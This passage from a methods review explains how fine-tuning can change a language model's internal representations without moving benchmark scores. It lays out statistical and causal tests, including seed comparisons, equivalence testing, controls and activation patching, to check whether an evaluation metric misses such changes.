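The most direct evidence comes from inputs that the benchmark left out. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" June is month 6, so the sum here is 6 + 4 = 10. The original model was always right for sums up to 12, but it answered only 36.3% of the full set of 1,074 questions correctly, in which sums went up to 96. The researchers fine-tuned it on the correct answers for sums up to 24, in several ways:

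| Fine-tuning on answers | Sums 2–24 | Sums 25–48 | Sums 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| All weights in layers 16–31 | 100% | 57.3% | 27.8% |
| LoRA of rank 1 in layer 4 | 100% | 68.2% | 30.7% |
| All weights in all layers | 100% | 78.5% | 42.2% |
| LoRA of rank 8 in layer 3 | 100% | 78.0% | 58.6% |

The four fine-tuned models all score perfectly on sums up to 24, but their scores differ by up to 31 points on the largest sums. If the test is meant to measure month arithmetic in general, accuracy on small sums misses a large difference between them. The perfect scores are an adequate description if users will only ever ask about small sums.

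Later training can also reveal a difference that the scores missed. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, a model that had almost stopped writing French recovered the ability immediately or slowly, depending on how far its representation of French had deteriorated.

A third kind of evidence concerns robustness. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models and then rounded their weights to fewer digits. Some of the smallest models had done well on ordinary text although their unembedding matrices had an extremely low effective rank. After the rounding, their predictions became much worse. This is a practical case of the difference in noise tolerance that Braun and colleagues derived for linear networks.

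Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is a less clear case. In the project that Zhang and Fan describe, two checkpoints had almost the same accuracy, but one was far more overconfident. Exact match doesn't measure this difference. That doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to count right answers, but one who wants to know when to trust the model needs a measure other than accuracy.

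### Geometry and training choices

Although low effective rank was a warning sign for rounding, Kulkarni and colleagues found it a poor guide to performance in general. Their models had 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and differed in the amount of training text, batch size, learning rate and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training.

On average, models with a higher effective rank had a lower loss. But effective rank varied by a factor of two among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and by a factor of eight among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5. Larger batches consistently raised effective rank without reliably improving the model. Lower weight decay reduced it substantially, with no consistent effect on performance. A difference in effective rank between two models may therefore reveal more about their training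 settings than about their quality.

Small Pythia models get worse towards the end of a long training run, and a popular explanation from earlier work is that their effective rank collapses. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested this explanation by training OLMo, a model of a different design, with the same configuration as the 14-million-parameter Pythia. Neither its rank nor its performance collapsed. When they trained it on less text with smaller batches, its effective rank fell a long way, but its loss still didn't rise. So a low effective rank can accompany a decline in performance without causing it.

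Effective rank before fine-tuning also did not reliably predict how well a model would learn Python code or how much it would forget in the process. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing geometric measures only between models with matched training, and only alongside tests of actual tasks.

These models are tiny, and most of the measurements concern the unembedding matrix. The effective rank of the last-layer hidden states varied little between training settings and didn't explain differences in performance either. The study also compares separate models, whereas drift and CKA compare a model with its own earlier version. The study therefore gives good reason not to infer ability from effective rank, but it doesn't show how often a large drift is harmless.

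### Where the largest changes occur

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* examines whether fine-tuning changes a model most in the parts that matter for the task. The researchers fine-tuned four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on classifying reviews as positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. CKA similarity between the original and fine-tuned hidden states was lowest, between 0.7 and 0.9, in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

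To find the connections that mattered, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection from one component, such as an attention head, to a later one. The researchers ran each text twice, once as it was and once with the crucial words masked, such as "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film". They then estimated how much the right answer's lead in the logits would change if an edge carried the signal from the masked text:

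$$S_{u\to v} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot\big(a_v(x) - a_v(x')\big)\big]\Big|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the lead, $a_v(x)$ is the activation at the receiving component for the original text, and $a_v(x')$ is the activation with the masked signal. The gradient gives only an estimate, so the researchers also replaced the signals directly. Replacing those on the 400 highest-scoring edges reduced task performance by 79% to 86%.

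These edges were concentrated in a few layers, most of which were not the layers that had changed most. The paper concludes that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to its causal importance, but it supports this with plots of the layers and gives no correlation coefficient.

This result makes it risky to assume that a large change is important, but the large changes may still have mattered. Replacing the signals on 400 random edges also reduced performance, by 44% to 67%, so the rest of the network contributed too. Hidden states also accumulate from layer to layer, so a change that begins in an important early layer can persist and grow until it is most visible in the last layers. A researcher would have to transplant the change from one model into the other to find out whether the change itself matters.

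Another experiment in the paper suggests that some of the changes mattered outside the training task. Fine-tuning on one task generally made a model worse at the others. The researchers froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest on one of the tasks. In all nine combinations tested, the model then did better on the other task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, with relative improvements of 2% to 84%. Part of this benefit may come from changing fewer weights, because the researchers did not compare the results with freezing an equal number of random components.

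### Present, used and decisive

Much of the disagreement about hidden states comes from confusing three claims. Information is present if someone can read it from the hidden states, for example with a probe. It is used if altering it changes the model's later computation, and decisive if altering it changes the answer.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a logit of 6 and "Lyon" a logit of 3. A probe can read the right answer from one direction in a middle layer. When a researcher erases that direction, the logit of "Paris" falls to 4. The model used the erased information, but it still answers "Paris" without it. If "Lyon" had started at 5, the same erasure would have changed the answer.

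Evidence that a model holds information missing from its answers is fairly common. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text output did, particularly for less common statistics. The labels may account for part of this advantage but not all of it, because the researchers could also beat the text output without labels for the statistic in question, by training on other statistics.

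When the comparison is strict, hidden states often add little to what can be predicted from a model's outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first predicted a model's mistakes from output-side information, then added the hidden states. It measured AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen mistake is rated more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct answer. On multiple-choice questions, adding the hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the increase was 0.004 or less, but the output-side prediction was already close to perfect.

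*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found even less. Hidden states predicted whether an answer would be correct only 2.4 points better than the best prediction from features of the prompt, a difference within the variation between parts of the data. The paper's explanation is that hidden states must encode refusal because the model decides whether to refuse, but they need not encode whether an answer is correct, since that also depends on the world.

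### Gains that depend on the baseline

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported much larger gaps. They took 50 questions $Q_i$ with a known right answer $A_i$ and a set of wrong answers $W_i$, and ran a frozen model on each question paired with each answer. The average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers gave a single direction:

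$$d = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\Big(h(Q_i, A_i) - \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{w \in W_i} h(Q_i, w)\Big)$$

The researchers took all hidden states from about two thirds of the way through the network and scaled them to length 1. To answer a new question, they computed $d \cdot h(Q, A)$ for every option and picked the option with the highest value. This raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B on the science questions of ARC-Challenge to 80%, from 48% when they picked the option the model gave the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 28.7% to 80.4%.

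How much hidden knowledge these gains reveal depends on what counts as the model's own answer. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways to score a multiple-choice question. Cloze scoring appends each option to the question separately and computes the option's log-probability, so the prompt never includes the alternatives. Lettered scoring lists all the options in the prompt, labeled A, B, C, etc., and takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability.

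Cloze scoring can underestimate a model's knowledge. Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and the model gives probabilities of 0.2 each to "carbon dioxide", "CO2" and "carbon dioxide gas", and 0.3 to "oxygen". The right gas has a total probability of 0.6. But if the options are "carbon dioxide" and "oxygen", cloze scoring without a correction for length selects "oxygen", because it compares 0.2 with 0.3. With lettered options, the model can put the probability of all three wordings on the letter for "carbon dioxide".

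Armstrong and colleagues used a form of cloze scoring with a length correction as their baseline. The correction helps longer options, but it doesn't add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. The model might therefore show some of its apparently hidden knowledge in its output if it could see the options. Comparing the direction with the model's lettered answers would test this.

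The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, but they depended on 50 labelled examples from that benchmark. A direction computed from ARC-Challenge raised TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points over cloze scoring in the three smallest models, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that models represent several separate kinds of correctness. The direction may also reflect the wording of right and wrong answers in each benchmark.

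The method failed when the model had to write its own answers. The model wrote five answers to each TriviaQA quiz question, and the direction selected one. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from greedy decoding, although a perfect selector would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the different format of the answers. Whatever the reason, a direction that separates prepared options doesn't necessarily contain information that could correct the model's own answers, let alone information that the model uses.

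### Changing the geometry on purpose

Better evidence that geometry can matter comes from changing it deliberately and testing the answers. In the months task, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* did this without any loss on the output. Llama-3.1-8B represents numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share one position, so the position encodes the last digit. The ideal position of a number $v$ on a circle with period $T$ is

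$$\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T}\Big)$$

The researchers trained a small LoRA in layer 4 to move the average hidden state in layer 18 for each starting month and each offset towards its ideal position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. In the original model, the positions are noisy versions of this pattern. Another term in the loss controlled how widely individual hidden states spread around their averages.

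Accuracy on the full set of questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% reached by the best LoRA trained on the right answers. Each method's figure is its best result from many settings. When the researchers chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36 only, both methods scored 62.8%.

The two kinds of training differed more on particular ranges of sums. With a LoRA of the same size in the same layer, the model trained on geometry scored 96.8% on sums up to 24 and 67.9% on sums above 48, while the model trained on answers scored 100% and 30.7%. A test limited to the training range would have favoured the model trained on answers, which generalised much less well.

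The particular geometry was essential. The same loss applied to randomly chosen planes gave an accuracy of 28.4%, below the original model. With the correct planes but shuffled target positions, accuracy fell to 10.2%. The successful version hardly affected scores on general benchmarks, with MMLU going from 65.4% to 65.5% and GSM8K from 52.5% to 52.0%. MMLU isn't expected to measure how well a model does calendar arithmetic, such as adding 40 months to June, so missing this change is not a flaw in the benchmark.

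A second task required the model to break lines of text at a fixed width. To do this, the model counts the characters in the current line, and its hidden states for successive counts lie along a helix. Training the states towards an ideal helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Training on the correct line breaks reduced it further, to 4.6.

Training towards the ideal geometry had worked, but the researchers then saw little improvement when they transplanted that geometry directly. For every months question, they copied the fine-tuned model's position on the trained circles into layer 18 of the original model and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. In the line-breaking task, the equivalent transplant reduced the error only from 13.5 characters to 12.9.

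In another transplant, the researchers copied only the 16 directions in which the two models' layer-18 states differed most on the months questions. Accuracy rose to 68.9%, while copying 16 random directions left it at 36.5%, so much of the benefit was in those 16 directions. Because a transplant could clearly change accuracy, an insensitive metric can't explain why accuracy stayed flat when they transplanted the circles.

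These 16 directions mainly carried the sum. Accuracy was still 60.5% when the researchers replaced each question's values with the average for all questions with the same sum, but 22.2% when they used the average for the same offset. Cleaner representations of the month and the offset had apparently led the model to compute a cleaner sum, which lay outside the trained circles. Earlier work had found that the model computes the sum at layer 18, so the transplant may have failed because the better month and offset were inserted there too late to be used.

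The sharper circles show that cleaner information about the month and offset was present, and the transplant shows that this information was decisive for very few answers at layer 18. The model may still have used it, because the transplant could have changed the probability of the right month without making it the top choice. The sum was both used and decisive. A researcher who had measured only the circles would have found a real change in geometry alongside a real gain in accuracy, and could easily have credited the gain to the wrong part of the hidden state.

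*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* intervened on representational geometry in a different task. The model receives one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", responds "left" or "right", and is told what reward it earned. At times, the correct responses for all four words reverse without warning. A model that has inferred the hidden rule needs only one mistake before it reverses all its responses, while a model that learns each word separately has to make a mistake on each one.

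In sessions where models made this inference, their hidden states tended to encode the current rule similarly across words. In the ideal case, switching the rule shifts the hidden states for all the words in the same direction, so the states before and after the switch form parallelograms. When the researchers added a geometric regulariser to the higher layers, the share of sessions with inference rose 2.7-fold. A session counted as showing inference if accuracy on the trial after the first mistake was significantly above chance, so a moderate improvement near that threshold could have raised the count substantially.

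Average accuracy over all trials would have been a much weaker test of the same behaviour. If the rule reversed every 40 trials, a model that learned each word separately, making one mistake per word, would score 90%, and a model that inferred the rule would score 97.5%. On the first new word after the initial mistake, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%.

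## How to test whether a metric is blind to an intervention

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested the sensitivity and specificity of the measures that researchers use to compare hidden states. They took models with known differences and checked whether each measure gave large distances for changes that affect what a model can do (sensitivity) and small distances for changes that don't (specificity).

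To test specificity, they compared BERT models pretrained with different random seeds, which perform about equally well. One measure, PWCCA, looks for the directions in which two representations are most strongly correlated. By this measure, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. To test sensitivity, they progressively deleted a layer's main directions of variation, starting with the weakest, and counted the change as detectable once the measured distance exceeded the distance between two seeds. In the last layer, CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then the accuracy of a probe for positive and negative reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch, reached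 its threshold after they had deleted about 85% of the directions, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended the approach to 24 measures and six tests. CKA ranked first for language models but eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks, so a measure that works well in one field may not work well in another. They also checked how well CKA tracked output differences between BERT models that differed only in their seeds. The correlation was 0.48 for output probabilities and −0.06 for accuracy. The models' accuracies may have been too similar for any measure to track the differences.

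The same approach works for task metrics. The eight steps below start with the checks that could end the investigation early. Most of the test designs come from 2026 evaluation studies of other interventions, such as compressing a model, scrambling a translated document or editing a robot's memory. These designs also work for fine-tuning, but the studies' numerical results don't apply to it.

### Step 1: Compare the internal change with seed variation

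A researcher should train several models with the intervention and several without it, compute the distance between every pair of models, and compare the average distance between the two groups with the average distance within them. If models from different groups differ no more than two runs of the same recipe, the experiment has not shown an internal change that the metric could miss.

Three runs per group are too few for a significance test based on regrouping the runs. Six runs can form two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the p-value is 0.10 even if the actual grouping gives the largest gap. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so the p-value can be as low as 0.008.

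Runs that start from the same pretrained model largely share a coordinate system, so centred cosine similarity is a reasonable first measure. CKA or the Procrustes distance is a useful second measure. If the two disagree, the cause may be a rotation or a single outlying input, and is worth finding before going on.

### Step 2: Work out how small a difference the benchmark can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test would usually find, where "usually" conventionally means 80% of the time. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is about

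$$(1.960 + 0.842) \times \text{standard error} = 2.802 \times \text{standard error}$$

The 1.960 sets the threshold for significance, and the 0.842 raises the chance of passing it from 50% to 80%.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get about half of them right. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, then

$$2.802 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} = 2.802 \times 0.0224 = 0.063$$

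or 6.3 percentage points. But if both models answer the same questions, only the flips can change the difference between their scores. With flips on 10% of the questions,

$$2.802 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{1000}} = 2.802 \times 0.010 = 0.028$$

or 2.8 points. Pairing the answers therefore reduces the detectable difference by more than half at no extra cost. The paired formula comes from *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which points out that the minimum detectable effect depends on the two models compared as well as on the number of questions. A smaller effect isn't undetectable. In this example, a true difference of 2 points would be significant about half the time.

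On small benchmarks, even large effects can go unnoticed. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their authorisation, has 45 paired scenarios. Its minimum detectable effect is about 18.5 points if 10 scenarios change outcome and 42.4 points if all 45 do.

McNemar's test is the usual significance test for paired answers. If the two models are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, in which a new method fixes eight answers and breaks one. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 in nine tosses:

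$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{9}{0} + \binom{9}{1}}{2^9} = \frac{20}{512} = 0.039$$

The test excludes the 11 tasks on which the methods agree. With 100 flips in 1,000 questions, 60 gains and 40 losses give $p = 0.057$, while 61 gains and 39 losses give $p = 0.035$. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided version to check whether an optimised model has become worse. The two-sided version is more suitable for a flat score after fine-tuning, because a change in either direction would be of interest.

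The calculations above account only for variation from the choice of questions, so they can show that two particular checkpoints differ but not that the training methods do. The scores of the three Greek reasoning runs described at the start have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With that much variation between runs, five runs per method would give a minimum detectable effect of about 7.8 points, however many questions the test had. Lowering it to 2.8 points would take about 39 runs per method.

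### Testing for equality

A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally good, because almost any two models will show no significant difference on a small enough test. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends declaring a margin in advance and testing whether the difference lies within it. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited came with a declared margin.

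The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). For a margin of $m$ points, one test must reject the hypothesis that the new model is worse by $m$ or more, and the other that it is better by $m$ or more. This means the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. With 1,000 questions, if 10% of the answers flip between right and wrong, the interval extends 1.6 points in each direction. An observed difference of 0.5 points then gives an interval from −1.1 to 2.1, which fits within a margin of 3 points but not 2.

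Showing equivalence often takes more questions than researchers have. Singh compared two ways of compressing Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The scores were 0.58 points apart, although 17.66% of the answers flipped. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would require 2,730 problems for 80% power. That figure is too low because the formula accounts for the chance of failing only one of the two tests. If there is no true difference, 2,730 problems give 60% power, and reaching 80% takes about 3,780.

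The choice of margin can decide the result of an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on puzzles in English and Korean. McNemar's test found significant differences of up to 4.8 points for four models, yet all 12 models tested for equivalence passed with a margin of 10 points. The two results are compatible, and whether a difference of 4.8 points matters depends on what the models are for. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models with different internal routing. All ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.03 in loss, but only five were at 0.02. Changing the seed of one model moved its loss by 0.013, so the stricter margin was not much larger than the noise.

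### Step 3: Run a positive control

An unchanged score is uninformative if the metric could not have detected a change. Researchers can check this with a positive control, which is a change whose effect they already know. That effect should be about as large as the smallest one that would matter. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* includes a control of about this size, in which a different type of router lowered the loss by 0.033, just over the margin of 0.03, and the test detected it.

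A control that is much larger than the effect of interest proves less about whether the metric can detect that effect. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, studied whether simulated robots use their memories. Blacking out the camera for 85 of an episode's 90 frames lowered the success rate from 94.0% to 73.5%. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the metric can detect small effects. The control also has to be the same kind of change as the effect. Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, gave an AI agent a file of biological evidence with one added line that stated the right answer 95% of the time. Accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 47.9% when the line was unrelated to the answer. As they point out, this shows that the test can detect the use of a direct hint, but the agent might still ignore evidence spread across the file.

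In a fine-tuning study, a suitable control might be a run with slightly less training data, if earlier experiments have shown that this lowers the score by about three points. If the control's score doesn't fall, the researcher should check for a floor or ceiling effect, or a fault in the scoring program, before concluding anything about the intervention.

A recent demonstration of a blind metric combines an equivalence test with a control on the intervention. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) studied a protocol in which professional translators score each passage of a translation while seeing the whole document. The protocol is supposed to reward consistency across the document. Kim and colleagues removed that consistency from some documents by assembling them from passages by different translation systems. In 18,420 annotations,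 coherent documents averaged 86.11 points out of 100 and mixed ones 86.93, and the scores were equivalent within a three-point margin.

People could notice the mixing. The researchers showed three raters 102 pairs of matching passages, one coherent and one mixed, without saying how they had made them. Asked which one read like the work of a single translator, the raters chose the coherent passage 87.3% of the time. The protocol was meant to measure this difference, but its scores didn't reflect it. All 14 automatic metrics that the researchers tested also gave equivalent scores.

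### Step 4: Run sham controls

An auxiliary objective changes more than the hidden states it targets. It may also add special tokens to the input, use extra random numbers or alter the size of the training steps. A sham run keeps as much of this procedure as possible but removes the part meant to change those states, so any effect that also appears in the sham run must have another cause.

Lin (2026), in *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, used two shams suited to an auxiliary objective. Lin's model saves computation by sending only some tokens through the full feed-forward network, and a JEPA-type loss trains a small predictor to forecast the result of each choice. In one sham, Lin kept the predictor but set the weight of its loss to zero. In the other, Lin kept the loss but shuffled the targets, so the predictor learned to match the results for the wrong tokens.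 Lin ran each version with three seeds.

With a weight of zero, the best next-token loss was 0.0121 higher than with the real targets, but with shuffled targets it was only 0.0030 higher. About three quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on matching each token with its own target. Comparing the real targets only with the zero-weight run would have made the whole benefit seem to come from the content of the predictions. Lin froze the main network and trained only the added parts, so the experiment provides little evidence about how fine-tuning changes hidden states throughout a model.

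Another sham replaces the internal change with a random one. Matching the two only by length can make the control too weak, as Ferrara (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. A random direction usually disturbs the model less than a meaningful one of the same length, so the real change looks special only because it disturbs the model more. Ferrara altered models' hidden states, asked the models whether anything had changed, and adjusted the length of the random changes to match the real ones' effect on the output probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B the match was close, with an average divergence of 0.231 for the random changes and 0.234 for the real ones. For Mistral-7B the random changes had about 40% too much effect, and the other models had only length-matched controls.

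If the real change has no measurable effect on the output, a random change can't be matched to it by effect, but a random change of equal length is still useful. If the random change alters many answers, the flat score is more interesting, because the model must be unusually insensitive to the change that fine-tuning made.

### Step 5: Vary the dose

If the auxiliary objective causes an effect, the effect should usually grow with the loss weight $\lambda$, at least over some range. A consistent trend over four or five weights is harder to explain by chance than a single difference. The weights should include very small ones, because Lin found little difference between 0.25, 1 and 2, although all three did better than zero, so most of the change must happen below 0.25.

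Putting a very large weight on the extra loss can make the results misleading, because it may damage next-token prediction. If exact match falls only at that weight, the metric can detect severe damage, but this doesn't show that it missed anything at lower weights.

The researcher can also vary the difficulty of the test. Brilli and Georgila asked an AI agent 96 questions about scientific papers and supplied the relevant passage. Replacing the names of genes, drugs and other entities with codes had no effect at first, because accuracy was 99.0% either way. They then blacked out more and more of the passage:

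| Words removed | With names | With codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.0 points |
| 33% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 1.0 point |
| 66% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 9.4 points |
| 100% | 53.1% | 39.6% | 13.5 points |

The names mattered only when the passage no longer contained enough information. Similarly, harder versions of a benchmark's questions might reveal an effect of fine-tuning that doesn't show when scores are already near the maximum.

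### Step 6: Rescore the same items with finer measures

Before building a new benchmark, a researcher can learn more from the existing one by saving each answer and running the models again on the reference answers.

| Measure | What it can add | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the reference | progress too small to switch a token | several different answers are correct |
| Logit margin | how close each token was to switching | the runner-up would have been just as good |
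| Divergence between output distributions | any change in the next-token probabilities | the change affects only unimportant wording |
| Flips | gains and losses that cancel in the average | repeated runs also produce flips |

The test should start with how the metric extracts answers. Singh rescored the same model-written text with a different rule for finding the final answer, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. An extraction error of that size could easily hide an effect of fine-tuning or create a false one.

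Finer measures can reveal effects that a yes-or-no answer doesn't. When Ferrara asked Qwen2.5-7B whether its computation had been altered, every answer that could be scored was the same. But the model's stated confidence distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647, where 0.5 is chance.

The number of flips needs a baseline from repeated runs. Luo, Xie and colleagues ran the same simulated robot trials twice and found no changed outcomes in 388 pairs. They then altered the robot's stored memories in three ways:

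| Change to the memory | Outcomes that flipped |
|---|---|
| None (exact repeat) | 0% |
| Smallest numerical change possible | 11.9% |
| Another memory containing the same fact | 13.1% |
| A memory containing a different fact | 14.2% |

The same-fact replacement, which combines a change too small to carry any meaning with the procedure for installing it, had almost the same effect as replacing the stored fact. The 14.2% in the last row is therefore not strong evidence that the robot uses the fact, although it looks strong when compared with the exact repeat alone. Averaged over the tasks, replacing the fact added only 1.0 point to the flips from the same-fact replacement, with a 90% interval from −2.3 to 4.4. The robot performed close to chance on these tasks, so the result may not hold for a more capable one. In another of the study's set-ups, repeating identical instructions changed about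 27% of outcomes, which would have hidden most effects.

A researcher should also measure how many of a language model's answers change without the intervention. Even greedy decoding can give a different answer when the software batches the questions differently, because tiny rounding differences can switch a token that was nearly tied with another. Evaluating the same checkpoint more than once shows how many answers change for this reason, and comparing training runs that differ only in their random seed shows how many change through ordinary retraining.

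With enough data, continuous measures will detect real but negligible differences. In Ferrara's largest experiment, which had 11,216 pairs of trials, the confidence interval excluded chance, but the AUROC was only 0.5007. An equivalence test put the advantage below 0.15 percentage points, far too small to be useful for detecting altered runs. Log-likelihoods and divergences therefore need a margin as well.

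### Step 7: Try new inputs, fresh probes and further fine-tuning

If the finer measures also show no change, the effect may appear only on inputs outside the benchmark. New test inputs should be chosen based on what the intervention was supposed to do. For example, a loss that brings together different wordings of a question should be tested on reworded questions, and a loss that aligns two languages should be tested on questions in the language left out of fine-tuning.

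Ding and colleagues compared 100 BERT models, fine-tuned with different seeds, that did about equally well on ordinary tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs designed to defeat a shortcut based on shared words, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. Distances between the models' hidden states on ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences, with rank correlations of about 0.46 to 0.57. On two other sets of difficult sentences, with models that also differed in pretraining, the correlations were at most 0.24. Internal distance can suggest that models differ in ways an ordinary test misses, but it can't replace testing them on inputs that would reveal the difference.

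Sometimes new inputs also need new reference answers. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents biological data files and edited some of them to remove or reverse the evidence for the benchmark's answer. Agents built on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% without any data. When the evidence was removed, the benchmark still gave 77% of full credit because it used the old answer key. It would also have given no credit to an agent that correctly followed the reversed evidence. Only 41% of runs gave the right answer on the original data and responded appropriately to both edits.

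Newly trained probes can show whether the hidden states contain different information, provided their accuracy is compared with a chance baseline. Ferrara trained linear probes to recognise altered hidden states, then repeated the training 200 times with shuffled labels. With only 48 test examples, 5% of the shuffled-label probes reached 62.5% accuracy or more, so a score of 60% could not have been distinguished from chance. The probes trained on the true labels scored 95.8% and 75.0%. Training probes on different amounts of data also helps, because the probe results for Mutlu's networks with reversed training orders differed with 50 labelled images per digit but not with 500.

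A researcher can test whether the models differ in what they can learn by fine-tuning both further on the same small data set and comparing their progress. Luo, Lee and colleagues did something similar when they returned French to the training data.

Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40% even if the intervention does nothing. The researcher should choose the main test in advance, or confirm a surprising result on new questions and new seeds.

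### Step 8: Intervene on the changed directions

The earlier steps can show that an internal change and a behavioural effect occur together. To test whether one causes the other, a researcher can patch the change from the fine-tuned model into the comparison model. Let $h_0$ be a hidden state in the comparison model, $h_1$ the corresponding state in the model trained with the auxiliary objective, and $P$ a projection onto the directions that changed most. The patched state is

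$$h = h_0 + P(h_1 - h_0)$$

If these directions produce the effect, the patched model should show at least part of it. Ablation, which removes the change from the fine-tuned model or sets the relevant components to a neutral value, should shrink the effect.

Both methods need random controls. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, studied models that judge from speech whether a person is cognitively impaired. In one model, switching off the 0.5% of feed-forward neurons that were most selectively active for healthy speakers reversed 88% of the correct "healthy" judgements. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers reversed 16% on average, so the chosen neurons had far more influence than their number alone would explain. The strongest results also held when the random neurons had activity levels similar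 to those of the chosen ones.

Probes did not reveal this concentration, because linear classifiers trained on random neurons predicted impairment about as well as those trained on the selected ones. The information was available in much of the network, but a small part of the network had most of the influence on the answer.

Neither a failed nor a successful intervention is conclusive on its own. Ferrara warns that other parts of a model can compensate when a researcher disables one component, so a weak effect doesn't prove that the component was unused. Patching can also change a model's answers when the patched difference was harmless in the original model. For example, if fine-tuning rotated the hidden states and the later weights compensated exactly, patching the rotated states into the comparison model would scramble its answers. The patch should therefore reproduce the specific effect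 found earlier, such as higher accuracy on reworded questions, rather than just change the answers.

### A worked example

All numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory fine-tunes a model to write database queries. It does five training runs in the ordinary way and five with an auxiliary loss that pulls together the hidden states of differently worded questions. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, average exact match is 51.0% without the loss and 51.4% with it. The team had decided in advance that differences under two points wouldn't matter.

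The average centred cosine distance is 0.12 between runs of the same kind and 0.30 between runs of different kinds. No other grouping of the ten runs gives a larger gap, and CKA shows the same pattern, so the internal change is real. The standard error of the difference in exact match, accounting for both runs and questions, is 0.9 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 2.5 points. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, which is just within the equivalence margin. As a positive control, the team removes some of the training data, a change that lowered the score by about three points in earlier projects, and the score falls by 2.9 points.

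Rescoring finds nothing either. Answers flip on 11% of questions between the two kinds of run and on 10% between seeds, and the log-likelihood of the references is almost the same. The team then tests the questions in new wordings written by people outside the project:

| Training | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| Auxiliary loss, half weight | 51.2% | 41.1% |
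| Auxiliary loss, full weight | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Auxiliary loss, shuffled pairs | 50.9% | 38.3% |

The gain of 6.5 points grows with the weight of the loss, and shuffling the pairs almost eliminates it. Patching the 16 most changed directions into an ordinary model raises its accuracy on reworded questions from 38% to 43%, while patching 16 random directions leaves it at 38%. Exact match on the original questions is blind to this intervention if the benchmark is meant to predict how well the model will serve people who phrase questions in their own way, but it is adequate if the model will only receive questions from a fixed template.

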